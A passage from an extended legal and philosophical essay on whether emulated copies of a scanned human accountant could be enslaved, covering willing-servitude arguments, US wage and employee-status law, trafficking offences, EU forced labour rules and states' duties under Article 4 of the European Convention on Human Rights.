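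The firm might try to use his argument by editing the stored file before running any copy. Copy B would then have wanted the work from its first moment, and no running copy would have had its wishes overridden. But the nonidentity argument works only if an unedited copy would have been a different individual from B. The philosopher Adam Bales gives the usual reason for thinking that designed AI meets this condition, which is that a system without the desire to serve would have a radically different psychology. An unedited copy of the accountant, though, would have almost the same psychology as B, with the same memories, skills and friends. The smaller the edit, the more natural it is to say that the firm took a particular woman's mind and changed what it wanted. A firm that changed nearly everything would have a better argument, but it would lose much of the person whose skills it had paid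 to scan.

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) rejects Petersen's conclusion even for minds designed from scratch. He considers AI servants that are happy, could leave at any time, and want only to serve. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, because everything they want depends on what somebody else wants, and because their makers gave them those wants in order to use them. He answers the nonidentity problem by denying that a wrong must leave somebody worse off. For example, a husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something he thinks is healthier may wrong her even if she is no worse off.

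Bales sets aside brainwashing that overwrites earlier desires, but one of the cases he relies on, from the philosopher Alfred Mele, closely matches copy B. Ann is industrious and Beth is not, so a dean hypnotises Beth until her mind resembles Ann's in the relevant respects. The two then want the same things, but only Ann seems autonomous, because of how Beth came to want them. Copy B is in Beth's position, while copy C is closer to Ann's. Copy C also has the accountant's other desires, so the objection to minds that want only to serve hardly applies to it.

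Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, object to willing servants on the ground of self-respect. They argue that AI deserving the same moral consideration as humans should appreciate its own worth and be free to explore values other than those its makers might impose. They are especially worried about servants that would cheerfully die for their owners' convenience. Their earlier paper, *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), argues that creating such beings would probably add to our duties towards them. If so, the firm could not excuse itself by saying that B owes it its existence.

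In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) applies the idea to Klara, the devoted robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, and calls her a slave so deeply chained that she could not even want freedom. Petersen had compared AI servants to employees who enjoy humble jobs. Schwitzgebel answers that a human dishwasher had, or should have had, a childhood in which to question other people's values, and keeps choosing the job because it suits the dishwasher's own interests. He concedes that a classical utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and suffering, would probably approve of a world full of delighted slaves.

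An emulation of an adult already remembers such a childhood. The accountant spent decades working out what she cared about, and unedited copies inherit those values. C's agreement therefore carries more weight than a newly designed robot's would, as long as C can still change its mind. The same history makes the treatment of B look worse, because the firm discarded the part that got in its way.

Some of the other objections also apply unevenly to copies. Pruss (2026) argues that making a digital person to serve our purposes treats that person as a mere means, even if our purpose is for the person to live freely. This applies to every copy the firm starts, since it starts them all for its own ends. Pruss also objects to designing a person's basic purposes in life. The firm did that to B, but the accountant's life shaped C's purposes. Chomanski, in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?*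 (2019), argues that programming human-level artificial agents to be obedient servants is unethical. Schwitzgebel summarises the complaint as one about manipulativeness, which applies to rewriting an existing mind at least as well as to designing a new one.

These philosophers are mainly asking what kinds of mind anyone may create, which the slavery bans do not answer. Even Petersen, the leading defender of willing servants, does not support the firm on ownership. He is strongly inclined to say that nobody can own a person, whatever the person is made of, and would let a robot servant leave the family that paid for it. A court could therefore free copy B without deciding whether Petersen or his critics are right.

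It is less clear what to do for B afterwards. It would probably ask to go back to work. Restoring the desires it had before the edit would mean editing its mind against its will a second time, and Petersen thinks it is wrong to thwart a willing servant's wishes once it has them. A judge might do better to take the file away from the firm, let B keep working for pay if it wants to, and give it independent advice about what the firm did to it. B could then ask for its old desires back, if it is still able to want them after the edit.

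## Whether unpaid emulated work is employment

If copy B went back to work for pay, a judge would have to decide what the firm owed it. In the United States the starting point would be the Fair Labor Standards Act, which requires a minimum wage and extra pay for overtime. A worker who claims under it has to be an employee, but doesn't have to prove that anyone owned or threatened them. It also makes no difference whether they enjoyed the work.

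### How American law decides who is an employee

The definitions in the US Fair Labor Standards Act, which FindLaw reproduces, are circular. An employee is "any individual employed by an employer", and an employer includes anyone acting "directly or indirectly in the interest of an employer". The Act defines "employ" broadly, to include "to suffer or permit to work". That phrase comes from state child labour laws, under which a factory owner could not avoid liability by saying that somebody else had brought the children in.

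The copies' main obstacle is the word "individual", which courts ordinarily read to mean a human being. If courts accepted the copies as individuals, the copies would have little difficulty meeting the rest of the definition, because the firm not only permits them to work but starts them for that purpose.

Courts then apply an "economic reality" test, which separates people who depend on a business for work from people who run their own. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) describes the department's newest version of the test, announced on 19 November. It has five factors, and the two that count most are how far the business controls the work and whether the worker can make a profit or a loss. If both point to the same classification, the department thinks that classification is very probably right, according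 to *DOL finalizes independent contractor rule, easing advisor classification fears* (Randall, 2026). The new version replaces a 2024 rule that had six unranked factors.

The lesser factors are the skill required, the permanence of the relationship, and how far the work forms part of the firm's production process. According to WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026), which summarises a law firm's analysis, the rule starts on 22 January 2027, and such rules may keep changing with each administration.

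Copy 412 would probably be an employee under any version of the test. The firm sets its tasks, clients, hours and speed, and the copy cannot make or lose money through its own business decisions. Only the skill factor weighs against employee status, because the accountant trained before the firm scanned her.

### Workers who denied being employees

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor* (1985), workers insisted that the Fair Labor Standards Act did not cover them. The foundation, a religious nonprofit, ran businesses including service stations, hog farms, a motel and a sweet-making business. About 300 "associates", most of them former addicts, vagrants or criminals, worked there for food, clothing and shelter but no cash. One testified that the thought of payment was "totally vexing to my soul", and the government could not produce any past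 or present associate who regarded the work as anything but volunteering.

Justice Byron White, writing for a unanimous Court, held that the associates were employees anyway. They had depended entirely on the foundation for long periods and expected it to support them, so their food and shelter were wages in another form. Even the witness who had called the thought of pay vexing said of these benefits that "we went out and we worked for them." Former associates described heavy fines for poor work and a rule that barred them from the cafeteria if they missed work, even because of illness. Current associates disputed some of this.

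White disregarded the workers' own view because, if people could give up the Act's protection by testifying that they worked voluntarily, employers could use their greater bargaining power to make them say so. This reasoning also applies outside religion. An owner who can edit its workers has far more bargaining power than the foundation had. Copy B would therefore not lose the Act's protection by sincerely saying that it loves accountancy and wants no money.

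The ruling also poses a difficulty for the copies, because the Court called the associates employees on the ground that they worked "in contemplation of compensation", and a copy that knows it will get nothing may not expect any. Its lawyers would say that it expects the firm to keep it running, much as the associates expected meals. The firm could reply that upkeep is not compensation, just as a horse's feed is not. But if that reply succeeded, an employer that gave its workers nothing would be in a better legal position than one that fed them, and the Supreme Court has consistently read the Act broadly.

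### Contracts and pay in Britain and the European Union

Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, an employee works under a contract of employment. The wider category of "worker", which minimum wage law also uses, still requires some contract to do the work personally. In *Uber BV v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court refused to treat the company's written terms as the starting point in deciding whether its drivers were workers, but it did not remove the need for an agreement. The firm never made an agreement with its copies. They could rely on the contract that the original signed, but they would then have trouble denying that its promise of unpaid work bound them.

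British law has previously denied enslaved people protections that it gave hired servants. In 1785 Lord Mansfield heard the case of Charlotte Howe, whose owner had brought her to England as a slave and who later needed poor relief from the parish of Thames Ditton. The parish owed support to servants hired for a year. Nobody had hired Howe, so she lost. Mansfield said that he had always dismissed claims for wages from people brought to England as slaves.

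Workers whose employers treat them as property still risk falling outside contract law. Mary Hounga came to Britain from Nigeria at about 14, under a false identity, and worked unpaid in a family's home until the family threw her out. An employment tribunal rejected her claim for wages because her contract was illegal. In *Hounga v Allen* (2014), the UK Supreme Court upheld her discrimination claim, but that claim did not rest on the contract.

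European Union law puts more weight on pay. Since *Lawrie-Blum* (1986), the EU's Court of Justice has defined a worker as someone who, for a time, performs services under another's direction in return for remuneration. Read literally, this excludes anyone whose employer pays nothing. But two years later the court heard the case of Udo Steymann, a plumber who belonged to a religious community in the Netherlands that met his needs and gave him some pocket money. It held that this support could count as indirect payment for genuine work. The copies could therefore argue in Europe, as under *Alamo*, that the computing power they receive is a form of pay.

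### Classifying the accountants

An American court could plausibly classify the copies in five ways. The table gives the usual consequences of each, assuming for all but the last that a copy can be an "individual".

| Classification | Wages and hours | Tax | Workplace safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Minimum wage, usually overtime | Firm withholds income tax and pays payroll tax | Firm must remove recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm |
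| Contractor | Whatever the parties agree | Copy pays its own | Mostly the copy's own responsibility |
| Volunteer | None | None, unless benefits are really pay | Usually outside federal safety law |
| Trainee | None, if the training is genuine | None, if unpaid | Usually outside federal safety law if unpaid |
| Equipment | None | Firm deducts what it costs to run | Rules protect only the people nearby |

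The Labor Department's rule on employee status does not affect tax classification or state law, so a copy could be an employee under federal wage law but not for tax purposes.

The firm would probably first argue that its copies are contractors, perhaps by registering a company for each one. That argument should fail, because the test for employment depends on what happens in practice. A copy that held its own keys, chose its clients and could lose money on a bad job would be a real contractor.

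"Volunteer" describes the accountants even less well. In *Alamo*, the government told the Court that it considers whether people receive benefits, whether they work less than full time, and whether the work is typical of volunteers, such as comforting the sick. The accountants prepare commercial accounts all day, which is not typical volunteer work.

The leading case on trainees is *Walling v. Portland Terminal Co.* (1947), in which would-be railway brakemen followed a crew around for about a week without pay. The Supreme Court held that they were not employees because they slowed the work down and replaced nobody. The accountant's copies, unlike the brakemen, arrive fully trained. The best candidates for trainee status are the 1,000 trial copies from which the firm chose copy C, provided that the firm threw away their practice accounts rather than selling them.

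The firm would most like to keep the copy classified as equipment. As Boyle writes, "Only those with legal personality can make legal claims", so a copy classified this way could not ask a court to change its classification, and someone else would have to ask.

### Which clock measures the wage

The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and 20 states still use it, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Jeffries says minimum wage must "be raised"*. Idaho, North Dakota, Tennessee and Utah are among them, so a copy would lose little by losing state wage protection there, since those states already use the federal rate.

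Suppose the firm runs copy 412 at 1,000 times human speed, so a shift that feels eight hours long to the copy lasts 28.8 seconds. At $7.25 an hour, the firm owes about 6 cents if pay is based on clock time and $58 if it is based on the time the copy experiences.

The difference grows over a week, because employers must pay one and a half times the normal rate for each hour beyond 40. If the copy works non-stop for a calendar week, the firm owes 40 hours at $7.25 and 128 hours at $10.875, or $1,682. The copy lives through 168,000 hours in that week, roughly 19 years, so its pay works out to about one cent for each hour it experiences. If a court counted the hours the copy experiences but still measured the week by the calendar, overtime would begin after 2.4 minutes and the firm would owe about $1.83 million.

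The firm would argue that hours are measured by an ordinary clock, and that human workers aren't credited with extra hours for working quickly. The copies could answer that a quick human still gives up only one hour of life per hour worked. In 1944 the Supreme Court described work as "physical or mental exertion" that an employer controls and benefits from, and the copy experiences eight hours of exertion. Congress also wanted the Act to support a minimum standard of living. A copy's main living expense is computing, which costs roughly in proportion to the experience it produces, so six cents would have to pay for a whole day of experience.

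The copies have the better argument from the law's purpose, but the ordinary meaning of the word supports the firm. The two sides would swap arguments if a copy ran at a thousandth of normal speed, because its eight-hour shift would take 11 months and paying for it by the wall clock would cost at least $58,000.

The Act exempts salaried professionals, including many accountants, from both the minimum wage and overtime. The exemption requires a minimum salary, which went back to $684 a week in 2024 after a Texas court struck down an increase. A firm that paid copy 412 that much could stop counting hours and run it all week for less than half a cent per hour of experience. A copy that did routine bookkeeping would probably not be exempt.

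A higher minimum wage would not settle whether to count hours by outside time or by the emulated worker's experienced time. *Map compares US states' minimum wage as changes proposed* (Hooson, 2026) describes a bill for a federal minimum of $25, which had received no committee hearing by 11 November and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. At that rate, the shift would be worth 20 cents in outside time or $200 in experienced time. The bill sets faster increases for employers with more than 500 employees, so if the copies counted as employees, the firm would face those increases even with no human staff.

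### Computing power as board and lodging

The Act lets employers count the reasonable cost of board, lodging and similar facilities towards wages. In *Alamo*, the trial court valued the associates' benefits at a little over $200 a month each, which the foundation could deduct from the wages it owed. That covered about 60 hours of work a month at the early 1980s minimum wage of $3.35 an hour. The accountant's firm would treat computing power as a copy's board and lodging and deduct its full cost.

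Labor Department regulations let an employer count electricity for a worker's personal use toward wages, but not power for commercial production, which is a business expense. Under the same distinction, the machine time copy 412 uses to prepare accounts is plainly for production. The firm could deduct only the cost of running the copy off duty. A firm that resets its copies at the end of each shift would have no such cost to deduct, because its copies have no time off duty.

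The regulations also bar employers from profiting from the facilities and require that workers accept them voluntarily. Voluntary acceptance would be hard to show if a copy's only alternative was to stop running.

### Whether a pause is rest

Under the same regulations, time belongs to the worker if they are completely relieved from duty for long enough to use it for their own purposes. A paused copy does no work, but it can't use the time for anything. If a court therefore counted a pause as work, a copy left in storage for a year would earn more than $87,000. It is more sensible to treat a pause as neither work nor rest, so that the firm owes no wages for it and cannot count it as a break.

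Whether a pause counts as rest matters more in Europe, because American federal law doesn't require breaks for most adults. The EU's Working Time Directive generally requires 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24, and defines a rest period as any period that is not working time. A firm could therefore comply by pausing its emulated workers for 11 hours every night, even though each would experience going straight from one shift into the next for years. To stop this, a court would have to hold that workers rest only if they experience the rest, a condition the drafters had no reason to state because they were writing for humans.

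### Minimum wages and unlimited copies

If anyone can copy a skilled worker at will, competition should push pay for emulated work down towards the cost of computing. The legal minimum would then set the wage in many jobs. It would hardly matter if the law counted hours by the wall clock. But if the law counted the time the copies experience, the firm's 1,000 accountants would cost $58,000 a shift, and the firm would have no reason to start another copy unless the extra work was worth $58. The minimum wage would in effect limit how many people the firm created, which no minimum wage does now.

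A minimum wage would also leave some existing copies without work. A human who cannot find a job at $7.25 an hour stays alive, but a copy in that position cannot pay the host that runs it. Unless someone provided unemployed copies with computing time, a law that protects them from low pay would lead to their deaths.

Even a copy that earns the wage may get no use from it. Suppose the firm pays $58 into an account for copy 412 after every shift, then resets the copy. After 260 shifts the account holds about $15,000, but copy 412 believes it is starting its first day.

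### What wage law can and cannot do

Wage law's larger weakness is that an employer can comply with it and still control the worker. The firm could pay copy 412 and still hold the keys, refuse to release the copy's file and start replacements whenever it liked. The Act also does not generally restrict dismissal, and a copy with no other host would stop running once dismissed. The slavery ban, if it applied, would end the firm's control regardless of what it paid.

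A firm that had to pay its emulated workers might recover the wages by editing the workers to give them back. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that nothing in the Fair Labor Standards Act prevented the Alamo Foundation's associates from voluntarily returning their pay, and the foundation's lawyer predicted that they would either return it or never claim it. But Labor Department regulations forbid kickbacks by requiring employers to pay wages "free and clear", and a court should treat wages returned because of such an edit as a kickback.

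Still, a wage claim may be easier to bring. The Secretary of Labor can sue without a worker's complaint, as in *Alamo*, where the workers opposed the suit. The Secretary later sued the foundation again to collect back pay, as Circuit Judge Fagg described in a later appeal. Such a suit could help copies that cannot complain because the firm has paused or edited them. The Secretary would not need to prove that the firm threatened anyone, and the firm would still owe the wages even if its managers honestly believed they were running ordinary software. Employers must also keep records of hours, and a data centre's logs would probably be more accurate than most time sheets.

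The Act also forbids retaliation against employees who complain, and lets courts order reinstatement, which for a human means getting the job back. If the firm deleted copy 412 for complaining, reinstatement could mean running it again from the latest file, though it might not remember the complaint. A worker normally has two years to sue, or three if the employer broke the law wilfully, so a copy's claim could expire while the firm had it paused.

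A person can claim unpaid wages as well as claiming to have been held in slavery or servitude. Siliadin won about €31,000 in unpaid wages from a Paris employment tribunal in 2003, two years before the European Court of Human Rights held that she had been in servitude. A judge reluctant to rule that a program can be enslaved might be more willing to order a firm to pay it $58. But to make that order under the American Act, the judge would have to call copy 412 an "individual", and lawyers for the other 999 copies could cite the ruling in suits for their freedom.

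## Whether selling or moving an emulation file is trafficking

The accountant's firm could also profit from her without running any copies, by selling the stored file. Suppose a bookkeeping company in London pays $2 million for the file, planning to start 500 copies, keep the passwords and pay none of them. The contract calls the deal a licence of data. If emulations are persons, the two companies have arranged the enslavement of 500 people before any of them was running. The laws on trafficking and the slave trade deal with this earlier stage, when somebody acquires, sells or moves people for others to exploit.

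### Act, means and purpose

The United Nations' *Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking in Persons* (2000), known as the Palermo Protocol, defines trafficking by three elements. The *act* is the recruitment, transportation, transfer, harbouring or receipt of persons. The *means* must be improper, such as force, deception or abuse of vulnerability. The *purpose* must be exploitation, which includes forced labour, servitude and slavery.

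The sale fits the list of acts well if the file counts as one or more persons. The firm transfers it, the London company receives it, and whoever stores it harbours it. The Council of Europe's anti-trafficking convention, which uses the same definition, also requires a victim to be a "natural person", so registering a company for each copy would not help the copies here either.

The means can be present even though nobody has to threaten or trick a file, because the list includes paying someone who controls another person to get that controller's consent. This would cover paying a relative to hand over a child. It also describes an ordinary purchase of the file, in which the London company pays the firm, which controls the copies, to let them go. Once any of the listed means is present, the victim's consent to the exploitation is irrelevant, so the London company could not defend itself by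 editing the file to produce willing workers.

Under the protocol, prosecutors don't have to show improper means if the victim is a child, defined as anyone under 18. If each copy is a new person from the moment it starts, every copy is arguably a child for its first 18 years. A court would probably reject this argument, because the rule exists to protect children who lack an adult's judgement, and the copies have the accountant's judgement. Prosecutors would need the argument only if nobody paid for the file, and even then they could rely on the copies' vulnerability instead.

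The London company differs from a rescuer in its purpose. A charity that bought the file to start one copy and give that copy the keys would also be paying a controller for a person, as abolitionists did when they bought people's freedom. This would not be trafficking, because the charity would not intend to exploit anybody.

### The slave trade and American law

The Slavery Convention of 1926 has a broader definition that requires no improper means. As printed in the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Series No. 778*, it defines the slave trade to include acquiring or disposing of a person "with intent to reduce him to slavery", buying a slave in order to resell him, and every act of trade or transport in slaves. The definition covers exchange as well as sale, so two firms that swapped an emulated accountant for an emulated engineer would be trading in slaves even if neither paid.

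The definition also covers "all acts involved in" acquiring a person with that intent. This wording could help emulated persons a great deal, because even if a stored file is not a person, selling it is arguably one of the acts involved in acquiring the people the London company will start from it.

The American offences are in the United States Code's *Peonage, Slavery, and Trafficking in Persons* (2023). Several are old slave trade laws about ships, which make it a crime to fit out a vessel for the trade, serve aboard one, or carry people out of the country for sale. These laws would rarely apply to a file sent over a cable, because it doesn't travel by ship. Section 1584 is more useful because it punishes anyone who knowingly and wilfully "sells into any condition of involuntary servitude" another person, and it doesn't specify how the sale must take place.

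Section 1590, which Congress added in 2000, covers anyone who knowingly recruits, harbours, transports, provides or obtains a person "by any means" for labour that violates the same chapter. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that the transfer itself involved improper means, but they do have to show that the labour is unlawful, for instance because somebody compels it with threats. The U.S. Department of Justice summarises the section as making it unlawful to "broker" people for labour, a word that would also fit selling scanned minds through an online marketplace.

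The same chapter makes it a crime to benefit knowingly from taking part in a venture that has broken these laws, if the person knew of the violation or recklessly disregarded it. A civil suit requires only that the person should have known. In 2023 a federal appeals court let a trafficking victim sue Salesforce for selling software and support to Backpage, a website that advertised her. A year later another appeals court rejected a suit against Apple and other technology companies over child labour in Congolese cobalt mines, reasoning that buying metal through a global supply chain is not taking part in a venture. A host that tuned its machines to run the London company's copies would be closer to Salesforce's position, while a client that only bought finished accounts would be closer to Apple's.

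The chapter's offences protect any "person", but only an "individual" can sue or receive restitution, which is money that a convicted defendant must pay the victim. Courts ordinarily read "individual" to mean a human being, so a court could convict the firm of trafficking copy 412 and then hold that copy 412 cannot recover anything. If restitution were available, it would avoid the dispute over which clock measures the copy's wage, because the defendant must pay the minimum wage and overtime or what the labour was worth to the defendant, whichever is greater.

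These offences also depend on what the Thirteenth Amendment means. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Trafficking*, forced labour laws are rooted in the amendment, while commercial sex laws seem to rest on Congress's power over interstate and foreign commerce. If the Supreme Court held that the amendment protects only human beings, Congress's authority to punish the sale of emulations under section 1590 would be in doubt. Congress could probably still create a new offence under the commerce power, because a sale of files between companies is clearly commerce.

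### Travel in Britain and named exploitation in the European Union

Under section 2 of Britain's *Modern Slavery Act 2015*, a trafficker is someone who arranges or facilitates another person's travel with a view to exploitation. The offence does not require improper means. Travel means entering, leaving or moving within a country. Harbouring and receiving people appear in the section only as ways of arranging their travel.

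In *Moon Swee How & Anor v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal confirmed that prosecutors do not have to prove force, deception or any of the other means in the treaties. Two people convicted of conspiring to bring sex workers to a brothel in Portsmouth had argued that they did. The prosecution accepted that the alleged conduct did not meet the treaty definition, but the court upheld the convictions because Parliament had reused much of the treaty wording and left out the means. It added that the offence may be complete before anybody has exploited the traveller. A seller is guilty if it ought to know that the buyer is likely to exploit the person, so the accountant's firm could not avoid liability by asking no questions.

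European Union law still requires improper means and lists the kinds of exploitation that count. *Directive (EU) 2024/1712* (2024) added the exploitation of surrogacy, forced marriage and illegal adoption to the list. According to the directive's preamble, all three practices could already be trafficking where the other elements were present, and legislators named them because they are grave and the number of cases was rising. EMN Belgium's *The revised EU Anti-Trafficking Directive enters into force* gives 15 July 2026 as the deadline for member states to change their laws to match.

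Campaigners for emulated persons could borrow this formula, since it extends the law without conceding that the old text fell short. But the directive already lists forced labour, and adding more kinds of exploitation would not settle whether emulations are among the persons it protects.

### Whether a stored file is a person

All these laws require the victim to be a person, and the firm has sold a file. The firm would argue that nobody can exploit a file because it feels and wants nothing, but this argument is much stronger for some files than for others.

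Suppose the firm pauses copy 412 mid-shift and sells the file holding its current state. When the London company restarts it, copy 412 will remember the column of figures it was adding up and find that it has a new owner. The nearest human case is a woman whom traffickers drug and drive across a border. They have still moved a person, even though she experiences nothing on the way. The firm could reply that she has a living body throughout, whereas a paused copy is only data. But if a court accepted this, the firm could do whatever it liked to its workers as long as it paused them first.

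The file made from the original scan is a harder case if nobody has ever run it, because no copy has a life to resume. The accountant herself might have one if a court accepted that she survives in the file, but courts have no precedent for that. Otherwise, the file contains everything needed to produce a person who does not yet exist.

Frozen embryos are the closest thing to an emulation file that courts have had to classify. In *Davis v. Davis* (1992), a divorcing couple's dispute over seven frozen embryos, the Tennessee Supreme Court held that the embryos were neither persons nor property, but deserved special respect because they might become people. The Alabama Supreme Court went further in 2024, ruling that the state's law on the wrongful death of children covered embryos destroyed in a clinic. Within three weeks, the legislature gave fertility clinics immunity from such suits.

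The comparison is limited because an embryo has no memories and needs a pregnancy to become a child, while the file could become 1,000 adults in an afternoon. Courts in embryo cases also give great weight to whether the would-be parents want to have children, and a firm that wants more accountants has no comparable interest. *Davis* is useful mainly for showing that a court can protect something for what it may become without calling it a person.

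The sale of a file that has never run is better treated as preparation for enslaving the people the buyer will start from it than as the sale of a person. If every stored file were a person, a host that backed up 1,000 copies every night would create 365,000 persons a year and kill most of them whenever it cleared its disks. Similarly, if somebody bought embryos to raise the children as slaves, the children could become slaves only after birth, but nobody would think the purchase innocent.

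American law already has ways to act at this stage. It punishes an attempt at section 1590 trafficking as severely as the completed crime, and an attempt does not require a real victim. In *United States v. Jungers* (2013), a federal appeals court reversed a lower court's acquittals of two men charged with attempted sex trafficking after they answered undercover officers' advertisements for fictitious girls. The men believed the girls were real, whereas the London company knows its workers do not exist yet, so its lawyers would try to distinguish the case. But the company intends to create those workers and make them work, and buying the file is a large step towards that.

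Intent would be harder to prove. A buyer might say that it wanted the file for research, or that it planned to pay every copy, and until it ran a copy there would be little evidence to the contrary. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop somebody who is "about to engage" in a violation. That would prevent the harm, but someone would first have to tell the government about the sale.

A convicted defendant would also forfeit any property used, or intended for use, in the crime, including the file, and the statute provides that "no property right shall exist" in such property. Freeing individual copies does little while the firm can start replacements from the file, and forfeiture could prevent that. The statute requires the Attorney General to use forfeited assets, or the proceeds of selling them, to pay the victims' restitution. The government could give the file to the accountant's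 copies. On a literal reading, it could also auction the file and send them the money, though a judge would surely look for a way to prevent that.

### Four ways to supply an emulated worker abroad

The London company could get its accountants without buying the stored file outright. The table compares four arrangements, assuming that a running copy is a person and remains one while paused.

| What the firm does | Whether a person moves or changes hands | Where the offence takes place |
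|---|---|---|
| Sends copy 412's only file to London | Yes. The firm transfers copy 412 and the buyer receives it | The United States and Britain |
| Sends a duplicate and keeps copy 412 | Nobody leaves. A new person begins when the buyer starts the duplicate, and the buyer harbours that person | Britain, after preparation in the United States |
| Rents out access to copy 412 | Nobody moves. The firm harbours copy 412 and provides its labour | The United States, and perhaps Britain, where the client uses the work |
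| Starts a copy on a rented server in Singapore | Nobody moves. A new person begins there, and the firm harbours that person through the host | Singapore, on a command from the United States |

When the firm sends the only file, computers usually write a duplicate at the destination and erase the original. The firm could argue that copy 412 never travelled, because it ceased to exist in America and a different person came into existence in London. That argument would be risky for the firm because it implies that the firm killed copy 412, and the maximum sentence under section 1590 rises from 20 years to life if death results.

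The British trafficking offence does not cover a firm that sends a duplicate to a London company. The offence requires arranging a person's travel, and a person who begins in London has not entered, left or moved within any country. The London company would still commit the separate offence of holding someone in slavery once it started the copy, and prosecutors could try to charge the firm with helping. The American wording fits better, since the firm "provides" a worker and the London company "obtains" one whether or not anybody travels.

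Renting out access resembles what happened to Siliadin when the woman who brought her to Paris "lent" her to another household, except that copy 412 stays where it is. The firm is plainly providing the copy's labour. Whether the client "obtains" a person is less clear. In 2015 Congress recorded that courts had read "obtains" in the sex trafficking statute to cover customers, and a prosecutor could argue that the word also covers them in section 1590. The client would answer that Congress then added "patronizes" and "solicits" to the sex trafficking statute to remove any doubt, but left section 1590 unchanged. A client in Dublin would have less room for argument, because the amended EU directive requires member states to criminalise knowingly using a trafficking victim's services.

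If the firm started a copy in Singapore, US courts could still try its managers for a section 1590 offence if they were American nationals or permanent residents, or were present in the United States. Cloud companies routinely move running programs between data centres, and if the programs are persons, each move within Britain or across its borders might count as travel. A company hosting a copy would be guilty only if it intended to exploit the copy, or knew or ought to have known that somebody else was likely to.

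### Whether digital work counts as goods

If prosecutors cannot reach a firm abroad, customs officers may be able to stop its products at the border. The US Tariff Act of 1930 bars imports of goods produced wholly or partly by forced labour in a foreign country. From 14 December 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3015* (2024) will go further by forbidding businesses from selling in the EU, or exporting from it, products made with forced labour anywhere. Both laws follow the ILO in treating forced labour as work exacted from a "person", so they would cover work done by emulations only if emulations counted as persons.

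The American ban covers "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise", which probably leaves out anything sent over a network. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a company had workers in Pakistan prepare digital models of patients' teeth and send them to Texas for 3D printing. A federal appeals court held that "articles", in another section of the same Tariff Act, means material things. If courts read the forced labour ban the same way, it would not stop enslaved accountants abroad from emailing their work to American clients. Printing the work might not bring it under the ban either, because business records in any medium are not goods for the purposes of the US tariff schedule.

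The EU's wording is more promising. Its forced labour regulation defines a product as any item that "can be valued in money" and is capable of being traded, and the preamble adds that the ban applies to products "of any type". Neither passage requires a physical object. An ecodesign regulation that the European Union (2024) adopted in the same year limits its definition to "physical goods", so legislators could have included the same limit in the forced labour regulation. But the EU's rules on liability for defective products state that products can be intangible, and give software as an example. The forced labour regulation has no such statement, so its definition can be argued either way.

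The European Commission's guidelines of June 2026 exclude services, even those linked to selling a product, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission publishes guidelines for the Forced Labour Regulation*. The guidelines are not binding, but Linklaters' *EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026) reports that the Commission made no changes before officially publishing them on 3 September. Preparing a client's accounts is a service even though the client receives a file. If the same copies wrote a tax program that the firm sold to thousands of customers, the program would be much more likely to count as a product.

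The EU's trafficking directive also distinguishes services from products, but its penalty applies to services. Its new crime covers people who knowingly use a victim's services, and its preamble says the crime should not apply to customers who buy products. A Dublin client who knowingly bought bookkeeping from trafficked copies would commit a crime, but the authorities could not ban the accounts. A client who knowingly bought the tax program would not commit that crime, though the authorities might order the program off the market.

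A product ban would do little to stop the sale of emulations themselves. It depends on how a product was made, not on how the buyer will use it, and the technicians who scanned the accountant's brain may have been free and well paid. The ban might apply if the firm ran copy 412 unpaid for five years, then sold its file at a higher price as an experienced accountant. Part of the file's value would then come from the copy's own forced work, so the file could itself be a product made partly with forced labour. But the ban would block the sale by treating the copy as tainted merchandise, and the regulation's preamble suggests that authorities donate, recycle or otherwise dispose of products seized at the border.

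## Whether states must stop private owners

The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, not companies, so Copy 412 could not sue the accountant's firm in the European Court of Human Rights. It would have to complain that a government had let the firm enslave it. That complaint can succeed only if the ban on slavery requires states to stop private slaveholders as well as to keep no slaves themselves. Lawyers call duties to take action of this kind *positive obligations*.

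### Three duties under the European Convention

The court first found positive obligations in Article 4 in Siliadin's case. It reasoned that a ban covering only what officials do would be ineffective, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). The guide describes three duties. A state must have laws and an administrative system that prohibit and punish slavery, servitude and forced labour. It must protect a particular person once officials know, or ought to know, of a credible suspicion that somebody is exploiting them or is about to. It must also investigate credible suspicions without waiting for the victim to complain.

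The European Court of Human Rights applied all three in *Rantsev v. Cyprus and Russia* (2010). Oxana Rantseva, a Russian woman, came to Cyprus in March 2001 on an "artiste" visa to work in a cabaret in Limassol. She left after three days and wrote in a note that she was tired and wanted to go home. Nine days later, the cabaret's manager found her at about four in the morning, took her to a police station and asked the officers to lock her up. They found no grounds to hold her, but told the manager to collect her instead of letting her go. He took her to an employee's flat. At about 6.30 a.m. she was lying dead in the street below, after apparently trying to escape from a balcony.

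Rantseva's father brought the case, and the court found that Cyprus had violated Article 4 in two ways. Its visa system made cabaret workers dependent on their employers, who applied for the permits, lodged bank guarantees and had to report anyone who left. The police had also failed to protect Rantseva. They knew traffickers used these visas, and the manager had told them she had recently abandoned her job and lodgings, yet they didn't question her before handing her back to him.

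The court held that Russia should have investigated who recruited Rantseva in Russia. It did not hold Russia responsible for what happened in Cyprus. It also found that Russia did not have to protect her before she left, because Russian officials knew only of a general danger to women taking such jobs.

If Article 4 protects emulations, the findings against both Cyprus and Russia are relevant to the copies. If an engineer smuggled copy 412 to another host, and the police recovered the file and returned it to the firm as stolen property, they would repeat the mistake of the Limassol police. Intellectual property law would also resemble the visa system, because it would make the firm responsible for the whereabouts of the person it was exploiting. A state that enforced the firm's title would be taking part in the abuse, which is worse than failing to prevent it. Under the finding against Russia,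 the country where technicians scanned the accountant would have to investigate the scan and the sale of the file, even if every copy worked abroad.

### How much a state must do

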